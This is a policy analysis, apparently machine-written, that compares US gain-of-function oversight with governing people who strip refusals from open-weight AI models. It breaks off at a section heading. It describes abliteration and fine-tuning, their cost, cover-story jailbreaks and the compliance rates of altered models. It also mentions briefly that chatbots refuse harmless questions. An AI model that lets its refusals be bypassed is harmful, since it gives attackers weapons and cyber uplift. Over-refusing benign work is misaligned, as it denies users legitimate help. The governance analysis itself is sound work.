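# Governing outside groups that remove safeguards from released AI models: what oversight of risky biology can and cannot offer

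## Open models, risky biology and why they are compared

Safeguard removal means altering a released artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. It affects open-weight models, which anyone can download, and is done by people outside the company that built the model. Several writers on AI governance have looked for guidance in the oversight of biologists whose experiments can make pathogens more dangerous. The United States has had such oversight for nearly fifty years. How much of it would work on people who alter AI models depends on what they do, who they are and what leverage anyone has over them.

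### Released models and their safeguards

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of words and word fragments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. A model that has only been pretrained has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency through further training, typically on harmful requests paired with refusals and on graded answers, until the model is likely to refuse certain kinds of request. This later training changes how the model behaves far more than what it knows.

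A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. These protections no longer hold once someone downloads the weights, because that user can leave out the filters and nobody else sees what they ask. The only protection that comes with the weights is the model's trained-in refusal, which is what "safeguard" means from here on, and the user can change that too.

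A modifier, meaning any person or organisation other than the original developer that changes a released model, can remove the model's refusals in two general ways. One is to train the model further so that it complies instead of refusing. The other is to edit the weights directly, which suppresses refusal without retraining; one well-known family of such edits is called abliteration. Modifiers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data) brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal difficult, and that thousands of text models altered to remove safeguards already exist.

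The developer of a closed model can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download from the hosting platform Hugging Face over three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that a platform can remove a model, which deters many casual users, but that determined users can find a copy elsewhere or keep their own. A developer who fixes a flaw in an open-weight model also cannot make anyone adopt the fixed version.

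Developers still release weights, for good reasons. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a downloadable one lets people without that money adapt it to a minority language or a specialised job, run it on their own machines without sharing private data, and look for its faults. Open models are also less than a year behind closed ones, according to a February 2026 estimate by Bengio and colleagues, so an ability now found only in a few companies' closed models may well be available to download within about a year.

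### Gain-of-function and dual-use research

In biology, a gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen constantly in nature, and biologists make them for many ordinary purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the phrase entered public debate in 2011 because of two projects on H5N1 avian influenza funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government sponsor of medical research. The virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds, and the projects examined how it might come to spread through the air.

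Supporters of this work argue that viruses mutate anyway, and that knowing which mutations matter helps scientists prepare vaccines and spot dangerous strains early. Critics reply that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could teach as much, and that a single accident or malicious use could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after several unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions whose projects it thought the pause covered. Case-by-case federal review followed in 2017.

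Dual-use research of concern, a related category, covers legitimate life-science work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm to the public, whether or not the experiment strengthens a pathogen. The concern is as much about knowledge as about organisms, because the hazardous product may be a paper or a genetic sequence.

Governments and research institutions have relied on three main tools to oversee risky biology. In expert review, specialists weigh a proposed experiment's dangers against its benefits before the work begins. Funding conditions make a grant depend on compliance, so a scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose the money. Local biosafety committees review and approve work with genetically modified or hazardous material at the institution where it takes place. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) counts these committees among the three pillars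 of institutional oversight, and NIH's current guidelines (NIH, 2026) require the institutions they cover to register one.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and sends possible cases to a single national review body. It replaced the 2024 policy and the oversight described in policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the new policy's breadth. In a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it warned that shutting down the categories of research the policy lists would impede the response to future outbreaks.

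### Where the comparison came from

An early version of the comparison was a question on an online forum, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*. The questioner, self-described as "highly uncertain and fairly confused", proposed a rough distinction between AI capabilities, which are things people want a system to do, and gain of function. The latter would cover abilities that no sane person wants a system to have, such as knowing whether it is running in the real world. Researchers cannot test a detector for dangerous abilities without first building some of those abilities, so the questioner suggested that perhaps they should take precautions, such as using only very simple simulated worlds.

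Respondents raised a difficulty that the idea still faces. One pointed out that "gain of function" in the biological safety debate refers to particular functions, such as transmissibility and host range, and does not cover a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin. An AI version of the term would therefore need to specify which functions are dangerous. Another argued that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, and that only the danger of the gained function counts.

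Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) made a fuller case in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. In export law, "dual use" describes goods with both civil and military applications, while in biology it describes research that carries both high benefit and high risk. They adopted the biological meaning and rewrote, for language models, the seven kinds of worrying experiment that a US advisory board had listed in 2007. An experiment that defeats a vaccine becomes a model whose output fact-checking and detection tools can't keep up with. One that widens a pathogen's host range becomes a technology cheap enough to widen the range of people who can misuse it. Several of these translations are loose, and none of the seven deals with removing a safeguard.

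The same paper contains the strongest objection to its proposal. Dual-use oversight in biology works largely through government research funding, and the companies that build leading AI models hardly depend on that funding. Development also crosses borders, so strict rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that any such framework for AI would lack "teeth". They rest much of their case on its symbolic and political value, whereas funders of biology research expect a good deal more from their own oversight.

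Later papers had narrower aims. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues that risks should be assessed early in the research process because AI is hard to govern. Brenneis proposes checklists, pre-registration (recording a study's plan before it starts), self-governance by scientists, and ethics committees that would review AI projects much as medical ones review trials. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on biologists' experience of deciding which research is dangerous. They want evaluators to test models trained on biological data, before deployment, for abilities that could help cause a pandemic.

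All these writers were mainly thinking of people who build, study or test AI systems, and most of the remedies assume a project with a start date and an institution behind it. Someone who downloads and modifies a finished model may have neither. US biosecurity officials have not closed this gap. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models and software, unless it involves an "entity of concern", a label for certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals. The U.S. Government's only provision for the overlap between AI and biology is an interagency group to monitor developments.

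### How far the likeness holds

Open models and risky biology are most alike in the information they release, and here an open-weight model is more like a published protocol than an escaped virus. Part of the alarm over the H5N1 projects was about the papers, because a published method might help someone repeat the work with bad intentions, and no one can unpublish it. Model weights can't be withdrawn once they are released either.

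Both fields also lack the data to settle arguments about risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects laboratory incidents in the United States, which makes it hard to estimate how often an altered virus might escape. For open-weight models, analysts often ask about marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

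The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the work produces. The H5N1 experiments created variants that could spread through the air between mammals and had not existed in nature, and a virologist often cannot find out what an altered virus does without making it. Removing a model's safeguards usually exposes dangerous knowledge that the model already had at release but that training had made it unlikely to explain. The original developer can therefore make the modification privately and measure the result before anyone else has the weights. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach its high capability thresholds.

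Further training can also add harmful abilities, not just expose them. Some developers now filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so a modifier who wants the missing ability has to put it in, which is a gain of function in the full sense. The evidence on filtering is encouraging but mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that it can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, while Casper and colleagues cite one attempt, on gpt-oss, that proved ineffective. The forum reply about the danger of the gained function is right about harm, since misuse does the same damage whether the model's ability was old or new. But the distinction between exposing and creating an ability affects who can assess the danger, and when.

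Pathogens and models differ more sharply in how they spread. A pathogen that passes between people multiplies without any further human decision. Pannu and colleagues prioritise such pathogens for this reason, and describe the harm from toxins and non-transmissible pathogens as "self-limited", even when it affects large groups. A modified model is closer to a toxin in this respect, because it depends on people to copy and run it. Laboratory accidents, which are prominent in the case against gain-of-function work, have only a weak counterpart in careless fine-tuning that erodes a safeguard.

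Models spread only when people copy them, which is little reassurance. Copies are exact and nearly free, they do not weaken or die out, and nobody can quarantine a file stored on thousands of private disks. The harm from misuse could also spread by itself. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If an open-weight model with that ability lost its refusals, someone could use it to develop a contagious pathogen, and whoever modified the model would be several steps removed from the eventual harm.

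The two activities also differ in the premises they need. US guidance sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels, each adding practices, equipment and engineering controls to the one below. A laboratory at the upper levels has an address, trained staff, specialised suppliers and, very often, a public grant. Someone removing safeguards from a model needs a computer, owned or rented, and the original developer has already paid for the expensive training. An inspector outside the building could miss this work entirely.

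This contrast is easy to overstate. Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote a 2007 report by the US National Research Council that described the materials for a biological attack as inexpensive and widely available. A good deal of legitimate biology also takes place out of the federal government's view. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. People who modify models often share the results. Although the modification itself is invisible, the altered model may be on a public page where anyone can inspect it, even if the person behind the account remains unknown.

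### Five conditions for transfer

These differences do not count equally against every form of oversight. That weights do not spread by themselves matters little to a funding agency, for example, while the absence of a grant matters to it a great deal. Judging the mechanisms one at a time requires a common test. The one used from here on is this text's own, and comes from none of the works named above. A mechanism transfers from biology to safeguard removal if five conditions hold there too:

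1. The activity is definable. People subject to a rule, and those who enforce it, must be able to tell whether a particular piece of work falls under it. Fine-tuning that erodes refusals by accident is an awkward case from the start.
2. There is an identifiable party. A grant application in biology names the scientist in charge and the institution. An altered model may have passed through many hands in several countries, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as unclear who should answer for the harm.
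3. Someone has leverage over that party, which is to say the power to withhold or take away a thing the party needs, such as money, a licence, access to a service or liberty.
4. There is time to act before harm. Review in biology can come before the grant and the experiment. For a model the comparable moment may be the original release, since after that anyone may begin without notice.
5. Someone can detect breaches. Without a fair chance of discovery a rule binds only those who would have behaved well anyway.

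A mechanism needs all five conditions, and whether they hold depends on who modifies the model. A university group that studies safeguard removal on a public grant has a name, an employer and something to lose. The holder of an anonymous account may meet only the first condition, and someone who alters a model at home and never shares it leaves almost nothing for an enforcer to find. A mechanism can therefore transfer to some modifiers and fail with others. The comparison must also be with biological oversight as it actually operates, including gaps such as private laboratories and unreported incidents, because a control that reaches only part of its field may still be worth having.

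## Who removes safeguards, at what cost and with what effect

People remove safeguards for research, on principle, for money and sometimes to do harm. Nobody keeps a register of them, so the evidence about them comes from the public pages where they post their models, the few who have explained themselves to journalists, and tests of what the altered models will do.

### Modifiers and their reasons

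Researchers did much of the early work on removing safeguards. According to Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), abliteration grew out of studies of how a model's weights produce refusals, and other researchers showed how cheaply further training could undo them. These researchers want to know how refusal works, or how much of a developer's protection survives release. Companies want to know the same about each other's products. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests in which it had removed the safeguards from a Chinese competitor's model. Some researchers also want officials to see the results. In April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

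Hobbyists often object to safeguards as a form of censorship. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that automates abliteration, told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use follows from that. He also objects that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable, which he says creates an intellectual climate he does not want to work in. He expects the existing power structure to become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

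Many people use models without safeguards for more ordinary reasons. Featherless' *Best uncensored AI models 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that sells access to hosted models, lists creative writing and roleplay as the main reason people look for them. Some users want pornography, and others are tired of chatbots that refuse innocuous requests.

Models without safeguards also have professional uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch bad actors and with cybersecurity research. Someone testing a network's defences has to imitate an attacker, and a model that refuses to do so is little help. Samuel Hunter of NCITE added that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

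Businesses have begun to sell to these customers. Abliteration, a start-up founded in 2025 in Palo Alto, California, is named after the technique and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on 31 August 2026 Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai, with many of the safeguards removed. Abliteration offers it for offensive cyber work, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai had published the weights on 25 August, six days earlier.

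An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models still will not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright suggests that the company is trying to attract developers who found mainstream safeguards too sensitive, especially those on Anthropic's Fable 5, which drew complaints in June for refusing harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The trade is young, and in October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

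There is less evidence about people with harmful aims. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a named building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another recommended Weidmann's program. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, reports malicious code, hateful and violent material, and sexual role-play that in some cases involved children.

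People who intend harm don't need to remove safeguards themselves. They can download a model whose safeguards have already been removed by someone whose motives may have been different. Most people who remove safeguards intend no harm, so a rule aimed at bad intentions would miss most of them, and they would be most of the people caught by a rule aimed at removal.

### How many modified models there are

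Sokhansanj made the most detailed count, using a program to search Hugging Face for repositories, the pages where accounts post a model's files. The program collected every repository whose name, tags or description contained at least one of eighteen terms. Some terms, such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", refer directly to safeguard removal. Others are less specific, so a storytelling model might be included for the word "roleplay" even though nobody has changed its refusals. Sokhansanj then excluded models that do not generate text and kept the doubtful cases. On 9 September 2025, the count was 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, on a platform with more than two million models.

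Growth was fastest in the second half of 2024. New repositories appeared in waves after major model releases, so modifiers evidently turn to each new model family. Models derived from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 16.6% of the total before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Growth had slowed by the end of the period, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models.

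The repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads, not far above the 38 million of a single popular, unmodified Qwen model. Five accounts accounted for 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty for 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of providers, but that would be about 65 accounts, which would include the top twenty and so have more than 85.8% of the downloads. The "five" in the results is therefore the figure to trust. The busiest account, which appears to belong to one contributor, had 1,593 repositories and more than a fifth of all downloads.

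An authority could apparently reach most of the supply through a couple of dozen account holders, but the main distributor of a stripped model may not be the person who stripped it. Several of the largest accounts specialise in converting and compressing models, including models that other people altered. Account holders also need not give their names. Sokhansanj tried to trace one prolific provider through British company records and found a likely name, but could not be certain of it.

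Download figures are also a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and someone who rents a new machine each week to run a model downloads it again each time.

Other counts differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Published August 2025 | Models classed as uncensored | 11,598 |
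| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text-model repositories matching any of eighteen terms | 8,608 |
| Michigan Public | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |

The largest figure includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads. The French company Mistral AI released this original pretrained model, which never had refusal training to remove. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* checked a random sample of 84 models and found all of them uncensored, but a model can be uncensored without having been modified. The NPR figures cover only abliteration, so they leave out models that people retrained to comply.

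The counts of 8,608 in 2025 and some 6,000 in 2026 are not comparable, so the drop between them does not show a decline. The only like-for-like comparison in the table is NPR's, which shows a tenfold rise in about two years, and part of that rise may reflect wider use of the label "abliterated". Repository counts also include duplicates, since one altered model may appear in several compressed versions, and they miss models that their modifiers kept private or posted elsewhere. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of several thousand altered models, with the number rising.

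### Cost and time

Removing a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model. Sokhansanj cites one team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology. Another team needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make a Meta Llama 2 model comply with nearly every request it had previously refused. Automation has since removed the need for much of the skill. Schwartz told NPR that the work used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and it can now take as little as a few minutes.

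Removing safeguards costs more for the largest models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly $4,400, to abliterate GLM-5.3. The company estimated that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The cost therefore ranges from almost nothing for a small model to a few thousand dollars for one of the most capable available. A university department or a small criminal group could afford even the higher figure.

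Running a modified model is now a greater obstacle than removing its safeguards. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card, but GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Vonk describes the barrier as having fallen from admission to an access programme for vetted defenders to the cost of renting hardware. Renting still involves a supplier who has the customer's payment details.

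Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so a committee that took a month to consider each proposed modification would reach its decision after they were already circulating.

### What the altered models do

Sokhansanj tested twenty of the modified models against five unmodified ones, using fifty unsafe prompts. Nearly all were direct requests, without trickery, on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. On average, the modified models complied wholly or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For a category of harmful instructions that included phishing scripts (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), compliance rose from almost zero to over 75%. Another AI model, GPT-5, classified the answers, and its classifications matched Sokhansanj's judgement on whether a model had complied in 99.7%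 of a sample of 300.

The gap is large enough to withstand most objections to the method, but it shows only how often the models complied. Sokhansanj did not measure whether their answers would have worked. Some of the prompts also tested rules particular to China, such as those on social stability, and not everyone would consider it dangerous for a model to answer them. Size made no systematic difference to how often a modified model complied, but it surely affects how good the answer is. The small models that people can run at home may comply but give wrong answers. The greater worry is a model that complies and is also highly capable, and so far those are mostly models that need powerful hardware.

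Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested more serious requests in a pilot study in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, and it either stated a harmful purpose, claimed to be for research, or gave no purpose. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, while keeping the technical content the same, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content.

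Two of the 27 models were versions that outsiders had stripped of safeguards and posted publicly. These two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with Sokhansanj's.

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 dealt with a far more capable model and a different danger, cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk breaks down the results by technique, with fifty trials of each variant. A cover story about the purpose of the work succeeded in 64% of trials with no change to the weights, and a technique that requires control over how the model runs succeeded in 92%. The abliterated version complied every time. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, abliteration cut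 the refusal rate from over 90% to between 2% and 12%.

None of these attacks worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Two of the three could not have worked, because Claude's customers have no access to the weights and cannot control the model in the way the second technique requires.

The same study measured the hacking ability that the safeguards had restricted. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, working code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. Other evaluators put the Chinese model further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released but placed it about four months behind the best American models. Vonk attributes part of the difference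 to scoring: CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Findings from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on the previous version also suggest a lag of a few months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed on cyber tasks like closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026.

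Removing a model's safeguards could itself limit misuse if it badly damaged the model, but the evidence that it does is weak. Anthropic saw no drop in performance on science questions after abliterating GLM-5.3. In Sokhansanj's tests, 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, compared with no errors from the originals. Featherless lists an altered version of Google's Gemma 4 whose maker reports a refusal rate of 0.7% and effectively unchanged quality, though the maker has an incentive to say so. Tech Against Terrorism cautions that abliterating the largest models is uncertain, that performance can suffer, and that a stripped model may differ from the original in other ways. But a model that has lost a little accuracy is still useful to someone whose requests the original would have refused.

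### How much danger removal adds

A model that complies with a request may not help the person who made it. Analysts use the word "uplift" for how much further a person gets with the model than without it. Most of the disagreement about models with their safeguards removed is about what "without it" means, and there are at least three possible meanings.

Weidmann's comparison to a search engine implies that a model stripped of its safeguards tells people little they could not look up. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by grading model responses against what a competent person could find through equivalent web searches in a similar time. About a third of all responses gave real assistance beyond that. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went further than public sources, and nine gave accurate,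 usable detail. This is decent evidence against the search-engine argument. But only two of the 27 models were stripped, so at least thirteen of the fifteen still had their safeguards, and the result is as much evidence against the safeguards as against removing them.

The added danger can also be measured against the original, unmodified model, and it is greater when that model's safeguards were good. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. For those tasks, a modifier would have had nothing to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the same model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed, so the result may not hold for every kind of request. With the unmodified GLM-5.3, a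 cover story already worked nearly two times in three. Abliteration closed the remaining gap and made the cover story unnecessary.

The last baseline is the stock of models already in circulation with their safeguards removed. Against that baseline, another altered copy of an old model adds almost no danger, but the first stripped version of a much more capable model may add a great deal. Repository counts are therefore a bad measure of danger, since several thousand variants of last year's small models could matter less than one good stripped version of GLM-5.3.

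There is little evidence of actual harm. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attributed attacks does weaken predictions of immediate disaster, but six weeks is a short time. An attacker who runs a model privately also leaves no record with its developer, so investigators might never learn which model was involved. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than thirty real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than seventy deaths. That total covers at least eleven tools, and it does not show how many of the attackers, if any, used a model with its safeguards removed.

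Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will change much, because terrorists have always preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism agrees about that preference but draws the opposite conclusion, because a stripped model on a private computer meets all three criteria and nobody else can see what its user asks. It also argues that a model may help by correcting mistakes or settling doubts, and that this help adds up over a long exchange even if the model never reveals a decisive secret. Hunter makes a similar point about tone. He found it jarring to watch an abliterated model greet a plan to build a bomb with cheerful approval, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other company. Counting refusals would not measure this encouragement, which search engines do not give.

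The same abilities also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can benefit them, even though they conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay written after an accidental attack on Hugging Face, treats that incident as an example of open models making cyber defence easier. But its argument is mainly about openness, and a defender who is content with the original model gains nothing from removing its safeguards. The case for removal is stronger where refusals obstruct legitimate security work, which is the market Abliteration targets.

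Anthropic's commercial interest is a fair reason for caution, since it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and convenient. The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* also notes the financial motive but still agrees with the warning. CAISI and Irregular, which do not sell a rival model, broadly support the claim about capability, although they place GLM-5.3 further behind the leading models than Anthropic does.

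The evidence is thinner for biology than for hacking. A tester can run an exploit to see whether it works, but nobody can responsibly check a weapon recipe by following it. A more informative experiment would give novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, let some of them use a model with its safeguards removed, and compare how the groups did. Neither Sokhansanj nor Tech Against Terrorism ran such a trial. Their results show that removing safeguards makes models answer requests they would otherwise refuse, but not how much those answers would help someone trying to make a pathogen.

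## Deciding which experiments and which modifications are covered

Every oversight system needs a trigger, a rule that determines which work it covers. Without a rule that people can apply, nobody can tell what is covered, and the first of the five conditions for transfer fails. US officials have rewritten the trigger for risky biology several times since 2012, and biologists still disagree about which experiments it covers. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a European guideline on modified models, which applies to all kinds of modifications.

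### From lists to consequences

The 2012 US policy on dual-use research of concern covered federally funded projects that used one of fifteen named agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and were likely to produce one of seven listed effects, such as resistance to treatment or easier spread. Reviewers then asked whether someone could directly misuse the results. A companion policy in 2014 had research institutions check their own projects against the same lists.

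A scientist can apply a list in minutes. Someone working on measles virus, which was not among the fifteen agents, could see at once that the policy did not apply. But a list covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it knew about. No list from before the end of 2019 could have named the virus that causes Covid-19, because nobody had identified it yet.

A rule based on a pathogen's properties can have the same fault if it uses the wrong properties. Separate federal reviews of potential pandemic pathogens, which began in 2017, concentrated on those with a high fatality rate. Covid kills a small proportion of the people it infects, but it devastated the world because it is so contagious. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that a draft from a federal advisory board proposed widening the reviews.

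The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. It expanded the list of agents and added a category for "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the policy used that phrase because "gain of function" was somewhat vague. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reported that the new rules brought more studies under special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised government policy as too lax, called the rules much clearer and more specific than the old guidance and gave them an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

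The July 2026 policy brought back the term "gain-of-function" and abandoned the list of agents, so whether an experiment is covered no longer depends mainly on which organism it uses. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move to an approach centred on what research might lead to.

### The definition of July 2026

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) under the 2026 policy if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one:

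1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules);
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, in medicine or farming, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
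5. altering its host range (the species it infects) or its tropism (the tissues it infects);
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

These outcomes cover a great deal of ordinary biology. A "biological agent" can be any microorganism, or component of one, able to harm a living thing or even spoil food or equipment. Adapting a human virus to infect mice, a common step in testing vaccines, alters the virus's host range.

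Most of the narrowing therefore comes from the second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy describes these as events with substantial negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The effects can include an "information hazard", so dangerous knowledge counts as well as dangerous organisms. A footnote adds that the possible benefit of research towards medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. Two scientists who agree about what an experiment will do may therefore disagree about whether it is DGOF research if they value its likely benefit differently.

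Federal agencies cannot fund DGOF research. A wider category, potential DGOF research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. An agency may fund this work after the national review body has examined it to ensure it is not DGOF research.

The line between these categories depends on likelihood, but the policy gives no numerical thresholds. The ban begins at a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. For potential DGOF research, the nearest guide is the definition of "has the potential", which requires that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome does not count if it is highly unlikely. Virologists could therefore disagree about a one-in-a-hundred chance, which one might dismiss as highly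 unlikely and another might consider far from trivial because the outcome could be a pandemic.

The policy also seems inconsistent. Its table of categories allows potential DGOF research after review, and applicants must submit a risk mitigation plan for such research. Yet the policy defines this plan as one that is not for carrying out "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Presumably the drafters meant that the plan should remove the danger before the work begins, but applicants have to guess at that meaning.

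### The argument over vagueness

Lipsitch liked this definition less than the 2024 one. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he said officials could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had applauded parts of the 2024 rules, but she said the new policy seemed intended to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research.

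There is already some evidence of overreach. President Trump ordered a pause on possible DGOF research in May 2025, and experts quoted in *Science* at the time called the order vague and overly broad, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted. The July 2026 policy largely repeats the order's wording. The Chinese news article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the pause stopped 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, work that NIH has identified as potentially DGOF stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements, which could still narrow the definition in practice.

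The reply to the critics is that any list misses new dangers, such as mirror organisms. 虎嗅网 notes that these could in theory threaten all life on Earth, but nobody has built one, so none could appear on a list of known pathogens. This is a good argument against relying on a list alone but a weaker one against having a list at all, since the 2024 policy combined a list with a broader category and drew fewer complaints about clarity.

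A biologist who is unsure whether an experiment is covered can ask a university committee or an official at the funding agency, and usually has months before the work starts. Most people who modify AI models have nobody to ask. With a vague definition, cautious people would have to guess whether their work was covered and others would have an excuse not to comply, so the definition for AI has to be clearer than the one in biology.

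### Why computational research falls outside

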